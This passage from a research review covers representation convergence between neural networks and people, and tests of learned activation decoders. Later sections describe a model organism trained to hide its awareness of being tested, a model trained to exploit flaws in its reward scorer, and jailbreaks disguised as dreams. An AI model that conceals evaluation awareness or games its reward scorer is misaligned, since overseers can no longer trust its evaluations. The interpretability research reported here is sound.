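| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small's early layers, large's late layers | Large's early layers, small's late layers |
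|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The stitched models worked, but none did better than the smaller original. The Gemma result of 3.28 is 0.92 above the large model's own error, so the correct next token typically got about 40% of the probability that the large model alone would have given it.

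Some tools transferred better than others. Averaged over eight tasks, a probe trained on Pythia 70M was about as accurate on translated activations from the 160M model as a probe trained directly on the 160M model. Transferred steering vectors that made Gemma answer in another language worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and vectors for following formatting instructions did worse. An SAE moved from the 2B to the 9B Gemma model left 42% of the variance unexplained, compared with 21% before the transfer. In the Pythia models, starting from a transferred SAE still cut the computation needed to train a new one by 30 to 50%.

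Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-2 features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features for subject matter tended to transfer either very well or very badly. This inconsistency is a problem for decoders, which mostly have to describe subject matter.

Other teams have moved steering vectors between models with similar maps. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) used vectors from small models to steer larger ones. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) found that one linear map could work for several of the eleven concepts tested. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used a map learned only from harmless requests to move a direction linked to harmful actions from Llama 3.1 8B to the 70B version,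 the largest receiving model in these studies.

Models from different companies may not have layers that correspond one to one. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, let each target layer draw on several source layers. Across 42 pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion weights, their map ranked the correct activation first 81 to 85% of the time, compared with 69 to 76% for the best method that used fixed layer pairs. Steering vectors and probes for false statements also transferred better. However, the map includes a small nonlinear network and mixes layers differently for each input, so it has more freedom to create agreement than a single linear map.

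In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) gave every model the same few hundred reference texts, called anchors, and described each new activation by its angles to the anchors' activations. This method does not require learning a map between models. Rotating a model's activations leaves these angles unchanged. The red square and red circle are 45 degrees apart in networks A and B but only 6 degrees apart in network C, so the method does not work for every linear map between models.

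Probes trained on one model's angles kept, on average, at least 85% of their above-chance performance when applied unchanged to another's. The comparison used six models from three families, with 3 to 8 billion weights, for most tasks. This is the strongest evidence of the group, because no trained map could have created the agreement.

The average combines very different results across tasks. When the task was to predict the correct answer to a two-choice question, transferred probes kept 99% of their above-chance performance on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but only 58% on TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions. On easy questions, the model is usually about to give the correct answer, so some probes may have detected the answer it was about to give rather than the true one. Transfer also sometimes failed even when a new probe could easily find the property in the second model,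 so a failed transfer does not show that the second model lacks the concept.

Words can also serve as shared coordinates. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) described activations by the words they make a model more likely to produce. They trained a classifier on Llama 3.1 8B to detect written reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer, then applied it to Qwen3 4B. It kept 81 to 89% of its accuracy. If the full accuracy was around 68%, as in their other tests on Qwen3, the transferred classifier scored only about 55 to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

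### Reusing a decoder on another model

A learned decoder needs a lot of training, and people then have to check its output. If a map could translate a new model's activations into an older model's, researchers could use the older model's decoder immediately. They might also hope that the earlier checks of its output still applied.

Moving a decoder between models requires a more accurate map than moving a probe does. A probe uses one direction, so the map only has to get that direction right, whereas a decoder can answer questions about anything in the activation, and an error anywhere could change its answer. Sudakov and colleagues trained their maps on about 1,000 conversations. If a concept never appeared in those conversations, or always appeared with another concept, the training data wouldn't determine where the map should send it.

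The older model may also lack a concept that the new model has. The map would still produce an activation, and the decoder would still turn it into a fluent sentence, but the sentence would describe a nearby concept that the older model does represent. Some loss is unavoidable when the new model is wider, because a linear map from 4,096 dimensions to 2,048 sends at least 2,048 independent directions to zero, and the new model may be using some of them.

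Researchers can measure some of the information lost in translation by translating activations into another model's space and back. When Chen and colleagues did this with the smaller Gemma model, its prediction error rose only from 2.52 to 2.53. For the larger model, it rose from 2.36 to 2.66. So a decoder built for the smaller model would probably miss some of what the larger one represents. Prediction error is an average, though, so it could stay almost the same even if a rare concept were lost.

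## Comparisons with human concepts and brains

A perfect translation between two language models would show that they represent the same things, but those things might not match any human concept, just as high-low frequency detectors don't. To find out how far networks share human concepts, researchers have to compare the networks with people, using brain recordings or people's judgements about which things are alike.

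### Vision networks and the visual cortex

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, asked whether the parts of a representation that networks share with each other are also the parts they share with people. They divided each layer's activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. They then gave each direction two scores:

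- **Universality:** how well a linear map from another network's activations predicts an image's position along the direction (the median over all the other networks).
- **Brain similarity:** how well a linear map from a person's brain activity predicts it (the average over eight people who viewed the same 872 photographs in an fMRI scanner).

The table shows how strongly the two scores were correlated:

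| Networks | Directions | Correlation | Allowing for rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with different seeds | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 with different designs | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 trained on different tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The most universal directions also tend to have the most variation, which could explain the link with the brain. The last column therefore shows the correlations after adjusting for each direction's rank. The adjustment cut them by roughly 40 to 50% but did not remove them.

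The untrained networks have the highest correlation, but a correlation only measures whether two scores rise together, not how high they are. The directions that untrained networks shared had much lower brain similarity than those that trained networks shared, so training brings networks closer to the brain.

Most directions in the trained networks were specific to one network, and brain activity did not predict them. Very few directions were predicted well by brain activity but not by other networks. In the last layer before the output, the most universal directions grouped photographs by subject, such as animals, food and sports.

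Chen and Bonner reduced each network to fewer than ten of its most universal directions with little effect on its measured similarity to the brain. They take this as evidence of a shared core. But the measurement is also too coarse to show whether networks and people share any finer distinctions, since so few directions are enough for nearly the full score.

*Alignment between Brains and AI* compared 630 language and vision models with recordings from the same fMRI project. Models that performed better also matched the recordings more closely, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. The participants were looking at pictures, so even the language result is about how models represent visible things.

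### What 162 vision models share

A direction that many networks share might still mean nothing to people. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking people to look at what the shared dimensions pick out.

They ran 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object through 162 vision models and recorded how similar each model's activations were for every pair of photographs. They then approximated each model's table of similarities with 50 dimensions. Each photograph has a loading of zero or more on every dimension, and two photographs count as similar if they have high loadings on the same dimensions. For example, a dimension with high loadings for animals makes all animals more similar to each other.

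The team matched each model's dimensions one to one with those of every other model. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners, corrected for chance. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. The realistic maximum is about 0.84, the agreement the team found when it repeated the analysis on a single model. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks scored near zero. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, by contrast, untrained language models scored higher than trained ones.

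Online participants then looked at the 64 photographs with the highest loadings on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They found no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. In 80% of the most universal dimensions, the photographs shared a kind of object or a concept, and sometimes also looked similar.

This is the most direct evidence so far that the features vision networks share are ones people can name. However, the photographs all show everyday objects, and most of the models were built for tasks that people find useful. The method also can't recover features in superposition, as Mahner and colleagues acknowledge.

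The dimensions that models did not share were just as important to each model as the shared ones. When the team removed a dimension, the damage to the model's table of similarities was almost unrelated to how universal the dimension was (the typical correlation was 0.08). A person who understood only the shared dimensions would therefore miss much of how each model organises its inputs. In the studies of SAEs, by contrast, the entries that recurred across training runs contributed most to the reconstruction.

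Models with more universal dimensions also predicted biological data better. The correlation was 0.74 for the activity of neurons in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. It was 0.76 for human choices in an odd-one-out task, in which people see three pictures and pick the one least like the others.

Accuracy on the odd-one-out task was low, though. The more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted 42% of choices and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. People disagree with each other on this kind of task, which limits any prediction to about 67%, so the universal half covered only about a quarter of the distance between guessing and that limit.

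Larger models and models that classified ImageNet more accurately did not have more universal dimensions. This fits poorly with Huh and colleagues' expectation that better models converge. Mahner and colleagues also conclude that no single choice of design, training objective or data accounts for universality, but some of their comparisons were too small to support this. For example, among ten networks trained without labels, those that learned by comparing images had more universal dimensions than the rest. The estimated difference was large but narrowly missed statistical significance.

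Training affected universality scores when it was unusual enough. Twenty-five networks had the same design, but each was trained on one narrow visual task. Groups of networks trained on similar tasks had average scores between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all 162 models. Object classification gave the highest score, and removing noise from images gave the lowest. In another comparison, a network trained only on faces scored 0.06, while networks of the same design trained on varied objects scored about 0.10.

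### Training networks towards human judgements

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) used the odd-one-out task to find distinctions that people make but networks miss, and then trained networks to make them.

They first fitted an affine map that adjusted a large vision network's activations to predict people's choices. This "teacher" network reached 61.7%, close to the 67% limit. The team used it to label many new sets of three ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned other networks on those labels. The table compares the networks with people before and after:

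| What the three pictures show | Before | After | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| A boundary between categories | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The correct answer is the one most people chose, so a network can score higher than individual people agree with each other.

The original networks distinguished categories well but represented the relationships between them poorly. One classifier placed lizards near plants and fruits because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After the extra training, it placed lizards near other animals.

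An affine map can't add information to an activation. It can only rotate, stretch or remove what is already there. The teacher's success therefore shows that most of what people use to make these choices was already in the large network, but weighted differently, like colour in network C.

The retrained networks also became more like each other, and Mahner and colleagues found that eight of nine networks trained this way had more universal dimensions afterwards. Many also got better at other tasks. When the networks had to learn new categories from one example each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. This could mean that human concepts capture something useful about the world, but people chose the categories in those tests.

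Muttenthaler and colleagues gave the same odd-one-out questions to two language models that accept images, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models did about as well as the better original vision networks, or slightly better, and much worse than the retrained ones. So training on a huge amount of human text had not taught these models to judge similarity as people do, at least for pictures. Both models are now old, and the test did not cover abstract concepts such as suspicion, which matter more for learned decoders.

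### Differences that networks have in common

Many networks differ from people in some of the same ways, and better training might not remove these systematic differences. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that most conventionally trained image networks rely on texture, while people rely more on overall shape. For example, most people would call a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin a cat, but many networks would call it an elephant.

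*MAME* found that people and networks matched fairly well on high-level features of images but differed in low-level processing. It suggests that the difference is partly because the filters in the first layer of ResNet50 are only seven pixels wide and miss gradual changes in brightness. Researchers first noticed different networks learning the same filters in the early layers, so networks can agree with each other there without agreeing with people.

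Some apparent differences between networks and people may come from comparing the wrong layer. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that convolutional networks matched people best in their final layer, while transformers trained on images with text matched them best in their middle layers.

### Chess concepts that people lacked

Networks trained on photographs and text might pick up human concepts from the data, because the data comes from people. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned entirely by playing against itself, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that the program's activations accurately predict many human chess concepts. This is good evidence that learners can reach the same concepts independently when they face the same problem.

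Stronger players do not necessarily have more human concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, accuracy fell to 50–65%.

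Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, and tried to teach them to people. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before choosing a move. The team compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones and searched for a direction *v* such that

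*v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ is the activation in the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ the activation in a worse one. Among the directions that met this condition, they chose the one that used the fewest neurons, approximately. Such a direction may represent something that AlphaZero is trying to achieve over several moves.

They then filtered the candidates in two ways:

- **Teachability:** An earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept had to learn from some of these positions and improve on others.
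- **Novelty:** The direction had to be easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's activations for its own games than from its activations for human games.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both tests. Many of the rest were probably familiar concepts or applied to only one position, so this figure does not estimate how many of AlphaZero's concepts are new to people.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts:

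| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, so several moves later AlphaZero could give up its queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position.

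The study is a promising proof of concept, but the evidence is limited. Each grandmaster solved only a few puzzles per concept, and the later puzzles may have been easier. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so the four grandmasters may simply have learned to look for odd moves. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, the mix of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3, which makes the improvement less certain.

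It is also unclear whether these are new concepts or new combinations of old ones. Schut and colleagues say that the individual elements of the plan were known, and that it is not obvious what its puzzles have in common. The grandmasters never received a name or description for any concept, so if they learned any, they learned them from examples. A decoder that only produces sentences might not be able to provide those.

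### Whether people need new words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that researchers should invent words for machine concepts. For example, OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" in 2017 that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it "sentiment" suggests that it matches the human concept. A new word would remind researchers that the machine concept probably differs from the human one in ways they haven't discovered.

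They consider the objection that the gap between human and machine concepts will close as models improve. They reply that the gap may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but will probably widen as machines overtake them. This reply is plausible but not conclusive, because a machine can outperform people without having new concepts. As Schut and colleagues note, it might calculate more, or reason in new ways with knowledge that people already have.

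Another objection is that existing words are enough, since people can describe an unfamiliar idea at length. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true of any concept, but say it would be too cumbersome, like having to explain what a house is every time you mention one. If a long description can always be accurate, the lack of a word makes a decoder's output less convenient but not necessarily wrong.

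More worryingly, a model may use ordinary words in unusual ways. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers added a new word to the vocabulary of the language model Gemma and trained only that word's representation, so that Gemma replied with a single sentence when asked for an answer described by the new word. They then asked Gemma for synonyms. One of its suggestions, "lack", seemed wrong to them, but using it in the prompt had a similar effect to using the new word. They call such a word a machine-only synonym. A person who read "lack" in an explanation would have no reason to think it meant short answers.

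### Why the agreement is partial

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis proposes that different learners form similar representations because they all model the same reality. On a strong version of this view, differences between learners are mostly errors, which should shrink as the learners improve.

Bosch and colleagues propose a different explanation, the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis. Biologists use "Umwelt" to mean the world as a particular animal perceives it. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers but can't see red, and neither its view nor a person's is the correct one. The hypothesis is that a learner's representations depend on its senses, goals, resources and surroundings, and that learners have similar representations to the extent that these overlap. On this view, vision networks resemble people because they train on photographs that people took, often to recognise categories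 that people named.

A May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong proposes a similar idea, the *convergent abstraction hypothesis*, by analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes independently because both have to swim fast. But that shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which lack one, look very different. In the same way, learners under similar pressures may arrive at the same concept, but a change in their design or training could lead them to different ones.

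The post's main example is adversarial images. A standard classifier and a person both label an ordinary photograph of an apple as an apple, but a tiny, deliberate change to the pixels can make the classifier label it a toaster. Researchers led by Fort trained classifiers to give consistent answers for the same image at several resolutions. Fooling these classifiers required changes that people could understand, such as adding spikes to an elephant and colouring it green to make it a "dinosaur". The original agreement between classifier and person was real but fragile, and this one extra constraint made it much more robust.

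Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is more ambitious, because it attributes shared concepts to the structure of the world rather than to pressure on the learner. One reader of the post objected that the two explanations are hard to separate. Wings evolved several times because of the physics of flight, so the pressure on the learner itself reflects the structure of the world. The objection works well for physics, but less well for a concept like "promise", which depends on how people live together.

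*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) offers a third explanation, that models converge on the structure of language. It compared 58 models of three kinds of data using a neighbour score that can change with the order of the two models being compared. The differences consistently pointed towards language. The paper presents its account of why this happens as an interpretation, not a proof. Since people made language, the result would also fit the Umwelt hypothesis.

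The two main explanations make different predictions:

| | One reality | Overlapping circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| More capable learners | Agree more, whatever their circumstances | Agree more only if their circumstances overlap |
| Remaining differences | Mostly random errors | Systematic, and shared by similar learners |
| Learners with unusual data and goals | Still approach the same representation | Form separate groups |

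Current evidence favours overlapping circumstances, but not decisively. The shared reliance on texture is a systematic difference, and the networks trained on faces or narrow tasks had less in common with the rest, but supporters of the Platonic view can reply that those networks had too little data or too easy a task. Bosch and colleagues also cite differences between species, such as the 16 types of light receptor in mantis shrimp. These are weaker evidence because Huh and colleagues already allow for differences in input.

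A better test would be to train equally capable networks on data and goals far from human ones, such as a bat's echoes or a bee's view of flowers, and then compare them on information that all of them receive. It would support the Platonic view if the networks came to resemble people as they improved, and the Umwelt hypothesis if they came to resemble bats or bees instead. Researchers would have to specify beforehand which circumstances should matter, because otherwise they could explain any agreement afterwards by finding something the learners had in common.

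Even if the Platonic view is right, machines may not converge on human concepts. That view predicts agreement among the best learners, and in chess the best learners are now machines. Neither view gives much reason to expect that people have words for features that only serve a network's own calculations. For example, some of the universal neurons in GPT-2 switch attention heads off, and people didn't need a concept for that before they built transformers.

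## What tests of learned decoders have found

A learned decoder has to put every activation into words, even when no everyday word fits, so a fluent answer isn't evidence that a suitable word existed. How far an answer can be trusted depends on what the decoder's training rewarded and how accurate the decoder is when researchers already know the correct answer.

### What each kind of training rewards

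Karvonen and colleagues trained activation oracles, which are question-answering decoders, on questions with known answers, such as what tone the model under study was told to use. This training rewards answers that match the text or its labels. It doesn't reward correct answers about a plan the model hasn't stated, because there is no known answer to check them against. It also doesn't reward admitting doubt, and the oracles often answer with little basis.

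Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) put a bottleneck between the activations and the decoder in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. An encoder reduces the activation at each token to 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, and the decoder receives only those concepts. Training starts with 48-token passages. The target model processes the first 32 tokens, the encoder compresses the activations for tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder predicts the final 16 tokens. The decoder then learns to answer questions about what the target model assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married.

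The first stage rewards any concept that helps predict text, even if a person would not recognise it. When one decoder had to detect that the target represented a user as male, the relevant concepts included one for the name "Jeff" and one for "Luis". The design's advantage is that a person can look up which concepts were active when the decoder produced an answer.

The two copies in a natural language autoencoder are the verbaliser, which writes an explanation *z* of an activation *h*, and the reconstructor, which turns *z* back into an activation *ĥ*(*z*). Training minimises the average error

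*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If activations are at an average squared distance of 0.50 from the mean, and the rebuilt ones miss by 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The decoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

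Neither formula requires the explanation to be true, or even readable. The verbaliser produced nonsense without preparation, so the team had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to write these descriptions and the reconstructor to work from them, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 before the main training. A penalty then discouraged the verbaliser from drifting too far. The plain English in the explanations therefore comes from Claude's guesses about texts, and training for reconstruction only had to preserve it.

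### Facts that the text did not contain

Decoders can get information from activations. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' tests, the target model had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. In another test, the target model had learned invented biographies of 100 people. Given activations for a sentence that contained only a name, oracles for openly released models got details such as the person's favourite food right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for the same models without oracle training.

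These oracles started as copies of the original model from before anyone taught it the words or the biographies, so they could not have known the answers already. The information behind their correct answers must have come from the activations, but most of their answers were wrong.

Huang and colleagues tested their decoder on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into helping with something it would normally refuse. When the harmful request was disguised as part of a dream, the decoder identified what the target was about to do 50% of the time. Every other method, including asking the target, succeeded less than 30% of the time. With a different disguise, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate, so the 16 concepts had left out important information.

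They also used the active concepts to check surprising answers. The target usually mentioned the user's safety when it refused to give instructions for building a bomb, but the decoder attributed about half of these refusals to legal liability. A concept related to law was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. This supports the decoder's explanation less than it seems to, because the concept's description also covers full stops and references to future events, so it might be active for many harmless requests too.

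A second, more convincing check examined a common error by the target model, which often answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned dates in about 30% of these cases, and concepts for dates were active in over 90% of them. Earlier researchers had corrected the same error by suppressing neurons related to dates.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their explanations by editing them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of the line, the explanation indicated that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, and rebuilt an activation from each version. They then scaled the difference between the two rebuilt activations to a chosen strength and added it to the model's own activation.

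The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. Some of its lines were odd, including one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat". Completely replacing the activation with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6.

Adding a direction built from the word "mouse" might only make the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd numbers much more common, although neither word names a number. The behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

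In one case, the explanations led to a discovery that the team could confirm independently. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations referred to that language long before the model used it, so the team searched the training data. They found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

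### Tests for hidden suspicion and hidden motives

Auditors most want to detect information that a model represents internally but leaves out of its output, such as that it is being tested. Anthropic reports that decoder explanations indicated awareness of being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. In the test for destructive actions, the model's output never included this suspicion.

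Nobody knows what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they added a direction for "this is a test" to the model's activations and fell when they subtracted it. It also tended to fall when they rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests. But rewriting a question changes the text as well as the model's beliefs, and a decoder that had recovered the text could recognise a test question without using those beliefs. The measure also missed cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the explanations mentioned this suspicion, partly because the team sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

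In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created a case with a known answer by training the language model Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its response whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention the test in its written reasoning. They tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations and scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random case with the symbol above a random case without it (0.5 for guessing).

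The activation oracle's best median AUC over four sets of prompts was 0.632. The same model without oracle training reached 0.580, also at its best setting. Linear probes reached 0.661, and a tool that lists the words an activation makes more likely reached 0.717. None of these methods is reliable enough to flag individual conversations. The experiment may be slightly unfair, because the model could have recognised the test only after the activation the decoder read. It also did not include natural language autoencoders.

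Anthropic has tested a learned decoder in an auditing game. AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. This training made the model do odd things, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the training data, agents with the decoder found the underlying motive 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

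That is an improvement on a difficult task, but the source of the information is less clear than in the secret-word test. The target had learned about the flaws from invented documents, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the decoder from a copy of that target. The decoder might have recognised a chocolate recipe in the activations and supplied the rest from its own weights. In that case, the auditor would still have learned something true about the target, but not necessarily what the target was representing at that moment.

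### False claims in plausible explanations

A decoder's fluent but false statements are called confabulations. To count them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 decoder on ordinary text and had a smaller Claude model compare each checkable claim with the text. About 64% of claims about the theme were true, compared with only 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the decoder named a source that the passage did not mention.

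Most of the false claims were still related to the subject. Claims that appeared in the explanations of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true, so the team looks for repeated themes rather than relying on single statements.

The reconstructor helps only a little in finding the false claims. Deleting true claims from explanations worsened reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to be used for judging individual claims. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly the same throughout training, even though reconstruction improved.

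Other researchers have found the same problem. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, quotes an evaluation in which nearly every explanation contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted.

### A decoder that started with false descriptions

A 2026 replication on the small language model Qwen2.5-7B shows that a decoder's reconstruction score depends little on whether its descriptions are true. The researchers used Anthropic's released code to train one decoder normally, then trained another with a warm start on false descriptions written by Claude. For example, Claude's description of an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art said the craft originated in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

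| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged plausible after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged plausible after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The decoder with the false start eventually rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible (a Claude model judged them false of the text). The normal decoder's claims became less plausible during training.

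One likely reason is that most of the score depends on a small part of the explanation. These explanations usually have three paragraphs, and the last describes the final token and what might follow it. Earlier work found that deleting this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two makes little difference. When the researchers trained a decoder on the final paragraphs alone, it reached an FVE of 0.67. Claude had nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, even when told to make everything false, so the false descriptions still contained the part that mattered most to the score. A high FVE is therefore weak evidence for claims in the rest of an explanation, where a claim about a plan would often appear.

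The other possible reason is that a false description can work as a code. Suppose a network has only two activations, one for dogs and one for trucks. If the verbaliser writes "truck" for the dog activation and "dog" for the truck activation, the reconstructor can learn to reverse the swap and reach an FVE of 1, although every explanation is false.

Denamganaï proves a general version of this point, showing that relabelling every explanation consistently leaves all reconstruction scores unchanged, as long as the reconstructor undoes the relabelling. Reconstruction therefore determines what the words mean only up to a relabelling, much as identical predictions determine a representation only up to a linear map. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) similarly argue that an explanation can contain enough information to identify an activation and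 still describe it wrongly.

Training removes some kinds of nonsense. In another version of the experiment, every warm-start description ended by stating that Carthage must be destroyed. The decoder stopped writing this within the first 100 of roughly 780 training steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it used some of the description's limited space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, so training is less likely to remove it.

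The study used one small, dated model and only 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's original configuration. The judge compared claims with the text, so a claim it marked false could still describe something the network represented. The Opus 4.6 decoder's claims were true far more often than those of either Qwen decoder, though its FVE was lower, at 0.61. The experiment therefore shows that a high FVE does not guarantee true explanations, but not that large decoders are as unreliable as these small ones.

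In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found a similar gap between reconstruction and usefulness in decoders for Qwen3-8B. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the decoders' explanations became less useful for identifying the period of a book or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving.

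The researchers also trained the decoder for fifty extra steps with a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones, as judged by a language model. This made the checkable claims much more accurate, but it also made the decoder somewhat less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. When they used the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. The reward applies only to claims that the language model can check.

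A reconstructor trained separately from the verbaliser could help detect private codes, because it would not have learned them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares such a reconstructor's scores with the original's. Denamganaï made a similar comparison and found no sign of a private code in a decoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The original reconstructor did have some advantage on explanations from a decoder for Gemma-3-12B. Explanations from both decoders misled readers, so private codes cannot be the main reason why explanations mislead.

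### Comparing explanations with the text itself

A decoder can also do well on a test without the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some existing benchmarks, descriptions of activations provide no information beyond what a model can learn from the target model's input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise expect that a language model given the full text would do well on all five tests they used to track their decoders' progress.

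Denamganaï measured how much a reader learns from explanations. For each of about 95 real conversations, a language model wrote a true account, then changed one or two claims to create false versions. A judge ranked the accounts using either the decoder's explanation or the transcript. The score is the judge's improvement over its result with evidence from the wrong conversation, as a share of the largest possible improvement. If wrong evidence gives 0.50 and a perfect ranking gives 1, a result of 0.56 is a gain of 12%.

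The judge gained 12% from explanations of Qwen's activations and about 25% from explanations of Gemma's. With the transcript, it gained 92 to 100%. The explanations were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58 to 74% for Qwen. This fits the training, in which the reconstructor has to find the right activation but never has to reject a false account of it. The judge gained 19% from an activation oracle's answers, though Denamganaï asked the oracle only one general question, and oracles are designed for specific ones.

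An explanation can't add information about facts that the transcript settles, but it may be easier to use. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model was more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. The explanations had brought out information that the model represented but left out of its answers. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the decoder for this.

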